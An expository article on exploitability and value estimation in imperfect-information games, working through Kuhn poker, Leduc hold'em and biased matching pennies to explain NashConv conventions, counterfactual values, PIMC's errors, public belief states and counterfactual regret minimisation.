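# Exploitability and Value Estimation of Learned Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games

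## What does it mean for a strategy to be exploitable?

In an imperfect-information game, a player must act without knowing everything that has happened. Poker is the usual example, because players cannot see each other's cards, and in the board game Stratego they cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. Chess and Go are perfect-information games, since both players see the whole board. A chess player with a perfect plan could publish it in advance and lose nothing, but a poker player who bets every strong hand and passes every weak one reveals with each bet that the hand is strong. Good play under hidden information therefore usually involves some randomness, and an opponent can profit from a player who randomises in the wrong proportions.

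Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent would win from a strategy, beyond what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. Researchers use it to judge computer players because a program can beat everyone it has met and still lose heavily to an opponent designed to beat it. The measure is hard to apply to the games people care about most. Two poker programs, DeepStack and Libratus, have beaten professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a strategy for that game, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*).

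Most of the theory is about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. Its main ideas all appear in a game small enough to solve by hand.

### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to three cards and one bet. Each of two players antes one unit and draws a card from a pack of a Jack, a Queen and a King. The third card stays face down. The first player then passes or bets one more unit, and the hand follows one of five betting sequences.

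| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass (fold) | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet (call) | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass (fold) | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet (call) | | higher card wins 2 |

Game theorists write such a game as a tree, called its extensive form. Each branch is a chance event or a player's action, and each endpoint has a payoff. A history is the full sequence of moves and chance events so far, including those hidden from some players, such as "Jack to the first player, King to the second, pass, bet". Kuhn poker has six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so it has thirty complete histories.

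The first player in that example cannot see the King. The same position with a Queen in the second player's hand looks identical, so the two histories belong to one information set, meaning all the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each of them. It has to prescribe the same behaviour against the King as against the Queen, because the player has no way of knowing which one is there. (Papers on reinforcement learning usually say "policy" for strategy and "information state" for information set.)

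Some actions in Kuhn poker are plainly bad. A player should never call with the Jack, which cannot win a showdown, or fold the King, which cannot lose one. Kuhn showed that both players can also do without an opening bet on the Queen: the first player may as well pass with it at the start, and the second player may as well pass with it after a pass. Five probabilities then describe everything that remains:

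- *a*: the first player bets the Jack
- *k*: the first player bets the King
- *c*: the first player, having passed with the Queen, calls a bet
- *q*: the second player calls a bet with the Queen
- *j*: the second player bets the Jack after a pass

Adding up the payoffs over the six equally likely deals gives the first player's expected winnings per hand, *u*:

6*u* = *a*(1 − 3*q*) + *c*(3*j* − 1) + *k*(*q* − *j*) − *j*

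The first term, for example, comes from comparing a bet with a pass when the first player holds the Jack. Against a King, betting loses one extra unit. Against a Queen, passing loses 1, while betting wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, which happens with probability *q*. Betting therefore gains an average of 2 − 3*q* over passing against a Queen, and the two deals together contribute 1 − 3*q*.

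Now let the second player set both *q* and *j* to 1/3. The first three terms vanish, and *u* equals −1/18 for every choice of *a*, *c* and *k*. The same expression, sorted by the second player's choices, reads:

6*u* = *q*(*k* − 3*a*) + *j*(3*c* − *k* − 1) + *a* − *c*

If the first player bets the King three times as often as the Jack (*k* = 3*a*) and calls with the Queen with probability *a* + 1/3, the terms in *q* and *j* also vanish, again leaving −1/18 whatever the second player does. Since *k* cannot exceed 1, *a* can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3.

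These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Each is a best response to the other, meaning a strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy. The first player has an equilibrium strategy for each permitted value of *a*, while the second player has exactly one. All of them give the first player −1/18 of an ante per hand, which is the value of the game. Kuhn thought this disadvantage plausibly came from being forced to take the initiative.

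Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. The most that the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second player can hold the first:

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂) = *v*

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two strategies and *u*₁ is the first player's expected payoff. The value *v* applies to the whole game. A position in the middle of a hand has no such fixed value, so many solving methods use counterfactual values for those positions. A counterfactual value is the expected payoff at an information set, weighted by the probability that the other player's actions and the deal lead there, as if the player had tried to reach it.

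### Why optimal play includes bluffing

Betting with the Jack, which loses every showdown, gives the second player a reason to call with the Queen. A second player who holds the Queen and faces a bet loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King, so compared with folding it gains 3 against a Jack and loses 1 more against a King. The two choices break even when the bet comes from a King three times as often as from a Jack, which is the ratio *k* = 3*a* in the equilibrium. If the first player bet only Kings, the second player would fold every Queen, and the King would never win more than the ante by betting.

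The first player can avoid bluffing by setting *a* to 0, but must then also never bet the King and instead wait for the second player to bet. Kuhn called passing with a strong card "underbidding". The second player, however, has only one equilibrium strategy, and it bluffs with the Jack a third of the time. If the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows the equilibrium (*j* = 0, *q* = 1/3), the first player can fold the Queen to every bet, bet every King, and earn 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18.

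Kuhn also solved the game for an arbitrary ante and bet, and the right amount of bluffing depends on their sizes. When the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player always bets the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability *bet* / (2 × *ante* + *bet*). When the bet is between one and two antes, the first player never bluffs or opens with the King, but the second player still bluffs. When the bet is at least twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the value of the game is zero. In these games, an opponent can exploit a player who bluffs too much as well as one who bluffs too little.

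### A player who always folds the Queen

Consider a second player who follows the equilibrium in every respect except one: when holding the Queen and facing a bet, this player always folds. Many cautious beginners would do the same. In the notation above, *q* is 0 and *j* is still 1/3, and the first player's expected winnings become:

6*u* = *a* − *k*/3 − 1/3

The first player's best response is to maximize *a* and minimize *k*, which means betting every Jack, and passing every King in the hope that the second player will bluff. The choice of *c* makes no difference, because the second player still bluffs at the equilibrium rate. This gives 6*u* = 2/3, or *u* = 1/9. The first player now wins 1/9 of an ante per hand instead of losing 1/18, so the fault is exploitable for 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6 of an ante per hand, or almost 17 antes over a hundred hands.

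The first player can get the whole gain by starting from the equilibrium without bluffs and changing only the play of the Jack, betting it every time. The first player is dealt the Jack in a third of hands. In half of those hands, the opponent holds the Queen and folds, so the first player wins 1 instead of losing 1. In the other half, the opponent holds the King and calls, so the first player loses 2 instead of 1. The average improvement is half a unit per Jack, or 1/6 per hand.

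The same fault does not lower a player's expected score against an equilibrium opponent. A first player who keeps to *k* = 3*a* and *c* = *a* + 1/3 earns exactly −1/18 for every value of *q*, including 0, because the equilibrium mixes bets with Jacks and Kings so that calling and folding are equally good with a Queen. Playing more hands would not change this, which is one reason match results are uncertain evidence about a strategy.

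The first player's best response depends on which mistakes the second player makes. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) plots the second player's strategies as a square, with the probabilities *q* and *j* as its axes. The square divides into six regions, and in each one a single deterministic strategy is the first player's best response. The boundaries cross at the equilibrium point, where both probabilities are 1/3. Every other point in the square is exploitable. The best response doesn't need to be random because the opponent's strategy is fixed and won't adapt to it.

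### Exploitability, NashConv and their conventions

Write *b*₁(σ₂) for the most that the first player can earn against the fixed strategy σ₂, and *b*₂(σ₁) for the most that the second player can earn against σ₁. The exploitability of each strategy is what the best response earns beyond the value of the game. That value is *v* for the first player and −*v* for the second:

exploitability of σ₂ = *b*₁(σ₂) − *v*

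exploitability of σ₁ = *b*₂(σ₁) + *v*

NashConv is the sum, over the players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response. For a pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, the two values cancel:

NashConv(σ₁, σ₂) = *b*₁(σ₂) + *b*₂(σ₁)

exploitability of the pair = NashConv(σ₁, σ₂) / 2

Because the game's value cancels, these last two formulas need only the two best responses. This is convenient because, as Timbers and colleagues note, finding the value of a game is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy for it. Averaging also has a natural interpretation for computer programs, which normally have a strategy for each seat. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes exploitability as the expected return of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games as first player and half as second.

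Papers differ on which of these quantities they call exploitability. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses the average, as Rudolph and colleagues do. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum, which is twice as large for the same strategies. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) define exploitability for one player's strategy, with the value of the game subtracted, and then report half of NashConv. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) compares published results with those from OpenSpiel, a widely used software library of games. It found that the original papers might report either exploitability or NashConv, and that poker papers sometimes express them in units of thousandths of a blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

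The table below shows how much this matters in Kuhn poker by applying four conventions to two cases. In the first case, the first player follows the equilibrium and the second player always folds the Queen to a bet. In the second case, both players choose every action uniformly at random.

| Reported quantity | Always folds the Queen | Uniformly random play |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over both players (NashConv) | 1/6 | 11/12 |
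| Average over both players | 1/12 | 11/24 |
| Second player's strategy alone, value subtracted | 1/6 | 5/9 |
| Second player's strategy alone, value not subtracted | 1/9 | 1/2 |

The same fault can thus be reported as 1/6, 1/9 or 1/12 of an ante. Failing to subtract the game's value is the most misleading choice, because the error depends on the seat. In Kuhn poker, it makes a faulty second player look less exploitable than it is, and it gives a perfect first player an "exploitability" of 1/18, which no first-player strategy could reduce to zero.

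### Leduc poker as a test game

Kuhn poker is too small to test a learning algorithm seriously, and full Texas hold'em is too large for exact measurement, so researchers often use a game in between. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) constructed Leduc hold'em in *Bayes' Bluff* to keep the strategic elements of the full game at a manageable size. The pack has six cards, two each of three ranks. Each player antes 1 and receives one private card, and a round of betting follows with a fixed bet size of 2. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and a second round follows with a bet size of 4. Each round allows at most two bets. A player whose private card pairs the shared card wins the showdown, and otherwise the higher card wins. Caen and colleagues count 936 information sets, compared with twelve in Kuhn poker. The game is still small enough for precise work, and they used a standard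 solving algorithm to compute a strategy with exploitability below one millionth.

Uniformly random play is a common reference point in Leduc, and two published figures for it differ by about a factor of two because they use different conventions. Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv, the sum over both players, of 4.74. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, a library of imperfect-information games, report the average, 2.3736. Doubling that gives 4.7472, which agrees with the first figure to within a hundredth of a chip. *BluffJAX* defines exploitability in words as the net utility that an optimal policy gains against the strategies, which could fit either convention. Its figure for random play in Kuhn, 0.4583, shows that it uses the average, because it matches the average of 11/24 in the table above. The same check can be used on any paper that includes a random baseline.

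A player who never bets and folds to every bet can lose only the 1-chip ante, so the best opponent wins 1 chip per hand. Random play in Leduc loses 2.37 chips per hand to its best opponent, more than twice as much, because it keeps putting chips into pots it is likely to lose.

Trained agents can be as exploitable as random play. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning method, and measured a NashConv of 4.78, slightly worse than random play. The agent lost only 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium strategy. They compare that loss with a NashConv figure, which exaggerates the contrast because NashConv is a sum over two seats and the loss is per game. Halving 4.78 gives a comparable figure of 2.39, so a worst-case opponent would still win more than three times as much as the near-equilibrium opponent did.

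Rudolph and colleagues object that success in a game as small as Leduc means learning very precise probabilities for a handful of recurring situations. In a large game, an agent has to play well in a vast number of situations it never met in training, and its probabilities need not be close to those of an equilibrium. Partly for this reason, they released exact exploitability calculations for five games with millions of information sets each. Leduc remains useful for checking that an algorithm works as intended and for studying faults whose effects need to be measured exactly, but a low score there is weaker evidence about how the same algorithm would do in a game thousands of times larger.

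### What zero exploitability guarantees

A strategy with zero exploitability earns at least the value of the game, on average, against every possible opponent, even one who has read the strategy and had unlimited time to prepare. That value can be negative. The first player in Kuhn poker, for example, expects to lose 1/18 per hand even with perfect play. If the players alternate seats, the advantages cancel and no opponent can do better than break even on average, though luck can still decide any particular match.

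The guarantee also doesn't determine how much the strategy will win from a weak player. Kuhn poker is an extreme case. An equilibrium first player earns −1/18 whether the opponent always folds the Queen or always calls with it, although a best response would win money from either opponent. As Hoehn and colleagues observe, the first player can hope to win in the long run only by leaving the equilibrium to exploit the second player's errors. The exceptions are blunders that are wrong against almost anyone, such as failing to bet the King after a pass, which an equilibrium player profits from without changing strategy. Larger games offer more opportunities for such blunders, but an equilibrium strategy can still win far less than a best response would. In Leduc, Caen and colleagues tested an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who raised far too often and whose exploitability was 1.26 big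 blinds per hand, and the equilibrium strategy won about 0.02.

Southey and colleagues therefore call equilibrium play pessimistic, since it prepares for an optimal opponent and real opponents are not optimal. This pessimism is easier to defend when the opponent is not known in advance. Rudolph and colleagues add a practical argument that in complex games, even a strategy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably against the opponents it meets. This has been observed in practice so far but not proven.

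Exploitability is also a poor guide to how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because they lose every game to their worst-case opponent. Yet perhaps nobody will ever discover how to beat the strong program, while any beginner can beat the one that resigns. The researchers suggest measuring this difference by how much training an opponent needs to learn to win.

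The guarantee fails with more than two players. A three-player version of Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria in which the second player can shift winnings between the other two by adjusting one probability. All three players remain in equilibrium, and the second player's own result stays the same. Either of the other players can therefore follow an equilibrium strategy and still earn less because of the second player's choice.

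## Why does a position with hidden information have no fixed value?

A chess program rarely calculates to the end of the game. It looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards to choose a move. This works because every chess position has one true value, the result if both sides play perfectly from there. The moves that led to a chess position don't affect its value, but in poker the earlier play does. When a player holding a Queen faces a bet, the value of the hand depends on how often the opponent would bet with a Jack, which the player can't see from the cards and bets on the table.

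In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player passes with the Queen and the second player bets. The second player bets every King and bets the Jack with probability *j*, so the bettor holds the Jack with probability *j*/(1 + *j*). At the equilibrium rate of *j* = 1/3, this probability is 1/4, and calling loses 1 on average, the same as folding. If the second player bet every Jack, the probability would be 1/2, and calling would break even. The first player's position is therefore worth −1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though the first player's card and the bets are the same.

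### Biased matching pennies

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrate the difficulty with an even smaller game. Player 2 chooses Heads or Tails, and player 1 then chooses Heads or Tails without seeing player 2's choice. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if both chose Heads, two units if both chose Tails, and nothing if the choices differ.

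Let *p* be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 having chosen Heads. On average, player 1 then earns *p* by choosing Heads and 2(1 − *p*) by choosing Tails.

| Belief that player 2 chose Heads | Heads earns | Tails earns | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Tails |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Tails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | either |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | Heads |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Heads |

Player 1 has only one information set in this game, and it can be worth anything from 2/3 to 2. To make it worth as little as possible, player 2 chooses Heads with probability 2/3. Player 1's equilibrium strategy is also to choose Heads with probability 2/3, which earns the value of the game, 2/3, on average whatever player 2 does.

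At a belief of exactly 2/3, however, Heads, Tails and every mixture of the two earn the same. A program that looks only for a best reply to this belief might therefore choose Heads every time instead of playing the equilibrium mixture. Player 2 could then switch to Tails and reduce the program's payoff to zero, so a strategy that is optimal against the assumed belief can be exploitable for the full 2/3. A small error in the belief can also reverse the best reply, which is always Heads at 0.67 and always Tails at 0.66. Programs that search for better moves during play need safeguards against this because, as Kubicek and colleagues note, any fixed belief about an opponent's past decisions can lead to a highly exploitable strategy.

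Player 2 runs into a related problem when looking one move ahead. If player 1 follows the equilibrium, player 2 loses an average of 2/3 with either Heads or Tails. A chess-style search using these values would rate the two positions equally and give no indication that player 2 should choose Heads twice as often as Tails. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, make this point with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses Scissors. Both players should choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%, but at equilibrium all three actions are worth zero. They conclude that the value of an action may depend on the probability of choosing it. In the penny game, if player 2 always chose Heads, player 1 would soon answer with Heads every time, and player 2's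 average loss would rise from 2/3 to 1.

### Counterfactual value

Solving methods therefore work with counterfactual values. Let *P*₋ᵢ(*h*) be the probability of reaching a history *h* when player *i* tries to get there, and let *v*(*h*) be player *i*'s expected payoff from *h* onwards under the two strategies. The counterfactual value of an information set *I* belonging to player *i* is then:

*v*_cf(*I*) = sum over *h* in *I* of *P*₋ᵢ(*h*) × *v*(*h*)

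Reinforcement learning usually estimates a different quantity, the average payoff on the occasions when play really arrives at *I*:

*V*(*I*) = sum over *h* in *I* of [*P*(*h*) / *P*(*I*)] × *v*(*h*)

Here *P* is the actual probability of arrival, which includes player *i*'s own choices. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, show how the two are related:

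*v*_cf(*I*) = *P*₋ᵢ(*I*) × *V*(*I*)

This holds because a player who remembers the past has made the same choices on the way to every history in *I*, so the player's own contribution is the same for all of them and cancels out of the fraction in the second formula. The player therefore also learns nothing about the hidden cards from their own earlier actions.

In the Kuhn example above, the first player holds the Queen, has passed, and faces a bet. At equilibrium, the second player holds the Jack and bluffs in 1/18 of all hands, and holds the King and bets in 3/18, for a total of 4/18. The ordinary value of the position is −1, and the counterfactual value is −1 × 4/18 = −2/9.

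The difference matters most at information sets that a player avoids. In the equilibrium where the first player bets every King, that player never passes with the King and then faces a bet. *P*(*I*) is therefore zero, so the second formula breaks down, and a learner that averages real outcomes has no data. The counterfactual value is still well defined. If the first player did pass with the King, the second player would hold a Jack and bluff in 1/18 of all hands. Calling would win 2, contributing 1/9. The hands in which the second player also passes add 5/18, for a total of 7/18. Betting with the King has the same counterfactual value, so the first player would gain nothing by passing instead.

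Brown and colleagues call counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) the most popular equilibrium-finding algorithm for these games. CFR repeatedly makes this kind of comparison at every information set and shifts probability toward the actions that would have earned more. The average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. In large games, programs have to estimate the values from samples.

Kovařík and colleagues concede that counterfactual values have no clear intuitive interpretation. The terminology is also confusing, because Kubicek and colleagues divide these values by *P*₋ᵢ(*I*) and call the result "counterfactual utility". Under their definition, the Queen in the example would be worth −1 instead of −2/9.

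### Averaging over guessed hidden states

An older approach is perfect information Monte Carlo search (PIMC). The program deals the hidden cards at random, consistent with what it has seen, and solves the resulting game as though every card lay face up. It repeats this for many deals, then chooses the action with the best average result. Frank and Basin (1998), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, identified two errors in PIMC, strategy fusion and non-locality, that remain however many deals the program examines.

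Strategy fusion means planning to act differently in situations that the player will be unable to tell apart. Suppose that player 1 in the penny game can take a guaranteed payment of 1 instead of playing, and that player 2 follows the equilibrium. PIMC would guess that the coin shows Heads two-thirds of the time and Tails one-third of the time. With the coin face up, player 1 always matches it, so the two cases are worth 1 and 2, and their weighted average is 4/3. PIMC would therefore turn down the payment and play a game that is worth only 2/3. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out that such an overestimate does harm only when a better alternative is available. If the payment were 1/2, PIMC would overvalue the game by the same amount but still make the right choice.

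Non-locality means that a position's value can depend on parts of the game tree that do not follow from it, because the opponent uses private information to choose actions. When the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet, the first player is equally likely to have been dealt the Jack or the King. A program that samples the two deals evenly estimates that calling breaks even and folding loses 1, so it always calls. A first player who bets every King and no Jacks then wins 1/18 per hand on average, even if the second player's strategy is otherwise perfect, whereas a second player using an equilibrium strategy would win 1/18. The program's estimate is wrong because it ignores whether the first player would have bet with the Jack.

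Long and colleagues describe a more extreme case. The opponent knows which of two hidden states the game is in, and ends the game immediately in the one where that wins. A player who gets to move can therefore be certain that the game is in the other state, but PIMC would still sample both and move at random.

Several later methods reduce strategy fusion. Information-set Monte Carlo tree search, as *MAPLE* (2026) describes it, builds a single tree whose nodes are information sets, which removes much of the inconsistency between separate searches. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the point at which the program treats the hidden cards as face up. Non-locality is harder to remove because, although a program could weight its guesses by how the opponent would have played each hand, a sensible opponent's play depends on how the program is likely to respond.

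Despite these errors, PIMC has worked well in some card games. According to Long and colleagues, it supplied most of the strength of the bridge program GIB, which played at roughly the level of human experts by 2001. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) still describes PIMC as the state of the art for computer bridge. To find out why it works, Long and colleagues generated artificial game trees and played PIMC against an equilibrium strategy. PIMC did worst in games where players could usually still change the result with their last move. They also tested it on 3,000 undecided endgames in Skat, a three-player card game, with three tricks left to play. It lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a strategy computed with CFR, though the true loss could differ because CFR isn't guaranteed to be optimal with three players. Only about 15% of Skat games are still undecided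 at that stage, so the expected loss over a 180-deal tournament was about 11 points, against a standard deviation of 778 from luck and other causes. Each card played in a trick-taking game also reveals some of the hidden information, whereas in poker no private card becomes visible until the hand is over, so PIMC's assumption that everything is visible stays wrong throughout.

### Public belief states

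Positions have fixed values again if they include the players' beliefs. A public state is everything that both players have seen, such as the bets and the face-up cards in poker. A player's range is the probability of each private hand they could hold, given that play has reached this public state. A public belief state consists of the public state and both ranges.

Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces 156 probabilities, one for each action with each possible card. The referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The players have no private information, and 104 probabilities, 52 per player, describe their beliefs about the cards. If the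 players know each other's strategies, this game is strategically identical to the original. Real opponents don't announce their strategies, so choosing which beliefs to use remains a problem in actual play.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value. In the penny game, after player 2 has moved, the belief is the probability *p* that player 2 chose Heads, and the value to player 1 is the larger of *p* and 2(1 − *p*). Player 2 can now find the right mixture by looking one move ahead. Always choosing Heads gives player 1 a value of 1, always choosing Tails gives 2, and choosing Heads with probability 2/3 gives the minimum, 2/3. The search works because the value of the resulting position depends on the probabilities with which player 2 chooses each move.

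The calculation needs both players' ranges, even though the player doing it knows their own hand. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give the example of a poker player with two Kings. If the player considered only deals in which they hold those Kings, the simulated opponent would respond as if it knew about them. A sound calculation therefore has to include every hand the player could have held.

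### What the value networks take in and return

DeepStack was the first program to use a neural network for these values in no-limit hold'em. As Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe it, the network's inputs are:

- the size of the pot, as a fraction of the players' total chips
- the public cards
- each player's range, as probabilities over 1,000 groups of similar hands

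The network returns a counterfactual value for every hand each player could hold, as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts these values so that one player's expected winnings equal the other's losses. DeepStack uses the network instead of searching the game beyond a certain depth. CFR changes the ranges on every iteration, so DeepStack has to query the network again each time, whereas a chess program can score a position once and keep the result.

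ReBeL, built by Brown and colleagues, takes in a public belief state and returns a value for each player's possible private states, such as the hands they could hold. It can also use a second network that suggests a strategy for each private state. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of input and output, but a single network supplies both values and strategies. The program also plays chess and Go, where each player has only one possible private state in any public state. Each player's range therefore gives that state probability 1, and the input is an ordinary board position.

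The networks return a separate value for each hand because the solver must choose how to play each one. These values need not be unique, even though the value of the whole public belief state is. In the penny game at *p* = 2/3, every strategy of player 1 is a best reply. If player 1 always chooses Heads, player 2 loses 1 after Heads and 0 after Tails. If player 1 plays the equilibrium mixture, player 2 loses 2/3 after each. Both pairs of numbers average to 2/3 under the belief, and a network could learn either. Brown and colleagues prove that the solver can still use any such set of values to determine how the overall value responds to a change in beliefs, and Kovařík and colleagues had no practical difficulty with the lack of uniqueness.

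A network with the right inputs can still return poor values. Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's network on millions of randomly generated poker situations. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most such positions would never arise. They credit DeepStack's success partly to the expert poker knowledge used to generate its examples. In their own test on a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play did well. Kovařík and colleagues, however, found that random situations worked well enough in three other games. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues found that their reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, a strong poker program, while their improved version of the same approach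 beat Slumbot by a very large margin.

### Why the input grows

The input needs a probability for every private state either player could be in. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so exact ranges for both players take 2,652 numbers, which DeepStack cuts to 2,000 by grouping hands. The input stays manageable because the betting is public, so a bet changes the probabilities of the existing hands but doesn't add new hands.

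When the moves themselves are hidden, the number of private states can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Ten secret moves with twenty options each would allow about 10¹³ private histories. Kubíček and Lisý tested games where the shared information at some decisions was consistent with more than 10¹⁸ states. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that ReBeL's input would be intractable in Recon Chess, a chess variant where players normally cannot see the opponent's pieces, because so little is common knowledge.

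Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in general, no context smaller than the public state is enough to compute optimal values, so any further reduction in a large game usually requires approximation. Kubíček and Lisý trained a model to sort the private states into a limited number of groups and searched over the groups instead. This made lookahead possible at every decision in their large games, and their agent won up to 80% of matches against one trained without it. However, the search treats every private state in a group alike, even when the best actions differ.

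Another approach avoids estimating values for ranges. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced multi-valued states, and *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) builds on them. When the search reaches its depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several ready-made strategies for the rest of the game. In the penny game, letting player 1 choose between "always Heads" and "always Tails" would be enough, because player 2's best strategy would then be to choose Heads with probability 2/3. Pluribus used this method to beat elite professionals at multiplayer poker, although the theory applies only to two-player games. Brown and colleagues point out that the method needs strong ready-made strategies, and that the computation required grows in proportion to their number.

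## How are values estimated from sampled play?

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson et al., 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to solve poker games too large for earlier methods. In CFR, two learners play the same game many times. The basic form goes through the whole game tree on every iteration and calculates every value exactly. Sampled versions estimate the values from a small part of the tree each time. Each iteration then takes far less computation, but the estimates are noisy, and much of the later research has been about reducing the noise.

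### Regret matching

An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the strategy actually played, summed over training. On each iteration, CFR takes three steps at every information set *I*:

1. It calculates *v*_cf(*I*), the counterfactual value of *I* under the current strategies, and *v*_cf(*I*, *a*), the value *I* would have if the player always chose action *a* there.
2. It adds the difference, *v*_cf(*I*, *a*) − *v*_cf(*I*), to the running total *R*(*I*, *a*), which is the regret for action *a*.
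3. It chooses the next strategy by regret matching, which gives each action a probability in proportion to its positive regret. Actions with negative regret get probability zero. If no action has positive regret, all of them are equally likely.

In biased matching pennies, player 1 wins one unit for matching Heads and two for matching Tails. Suppose both players start at 50:50. Player 1 earns 3/4 on average, but would have earned 1/2 by always playing Heads and 1 by always playing Tails. The regrets are −1/4 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so player 1 plays Tails every time on the next iteration. Player 2 would have lost less with Heads, so player 2 switches to Heads every time.

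| Iteration | Player 1 chooses Heads | Player 2 chooses Heads | Player 1's regrets afterwards (Heads, Tails) | Player 2's regrets afterwards (Heads, Tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, −2.25 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1, −0.5 | 0.25, −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, −1.5 | 0.25, −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1, −2.5 | 0.25, 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1, −3.5 | 0.25, 1 |
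| 7 | 1 | 1/5 | 1, −2.1 | −0.55, 1.2 |

The strategies do not settle. On the seventh iteration, player 2 goes from always choosing Heads to choosing Tails 80% of the time. The averages over the seven iterations are steadier. Player 1 chose Heads 75% of the time and player 2 chose it 81% of the time, both closer to the equilibrium rate of two-thirds than the initial 50%. CFR outputs this average strategy, and its guarantee applies to the average rather than to the latest strategy.

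In a game with several decisions, the average strategy at an information set weights each iteration by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there. Suppose a player's earlier actions lead to a decision with probability 0.9 on one iteration, where the player always calls, and with probability 0.1 on the next, where the player always folds. The average strategy calls 90% of the time, rather than the 50% that an unweighted average would give.

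The regrets, by contrast, are based on counterfactual values, which leave out the player's own probability of reaching an information set, so they stay up to date even at information sets the player has stopped visiting.

### From regret to exploitability

A player's overall regret compares what the player earned over *T* iterations with what the best single strategy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. The best single strategy against that sequence is a best response to the opponent's average strategy. Player 1's overall regret is therefore *T* × *b*₁(average σ₂) minus player 1's actual earnings, and player 2's is *T* × *b*₂(average σ₁) minus player 2's actual earnings. In a zero-sum game the actual earnings cancel when the two are added, which leaves:

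NashConv(average σ₁, average σ₂) = (*R*₁ + *R*₂) / *T*

The penny game confirms this. After seven iterations, the largest regrets are 1 for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2, so the formula gives 2.2/7, or 0.314. Calculating the best responses directly gives the same number, 0.814 − 0.5. Player 1 can earn 0.814 by always choosing Heads against a player 2 who chooses Heads 81.4% of the time, and player 2 can hold the loss to 0.5 by always choosing Tails against a player 1 who chooses Heads 75% of the time.

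Zinkevich and colleagues state that if both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. Exploitability, averaged over the two players, is then below ε.

Regret matching acts on one information set at a time, so something has to connect the regrets at single information sets to a player's overall regret. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the overall regret is never more than the sum, over the player's information sets, of the largest positive regret at each. A learner can therefore deal with each information set separately. They also proved that regret matching keeps the average overall regret within this limit:

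*R*ᵢ / *T* ≤ Δ × |*I*ᵢ| × √|*A*| / √*T*

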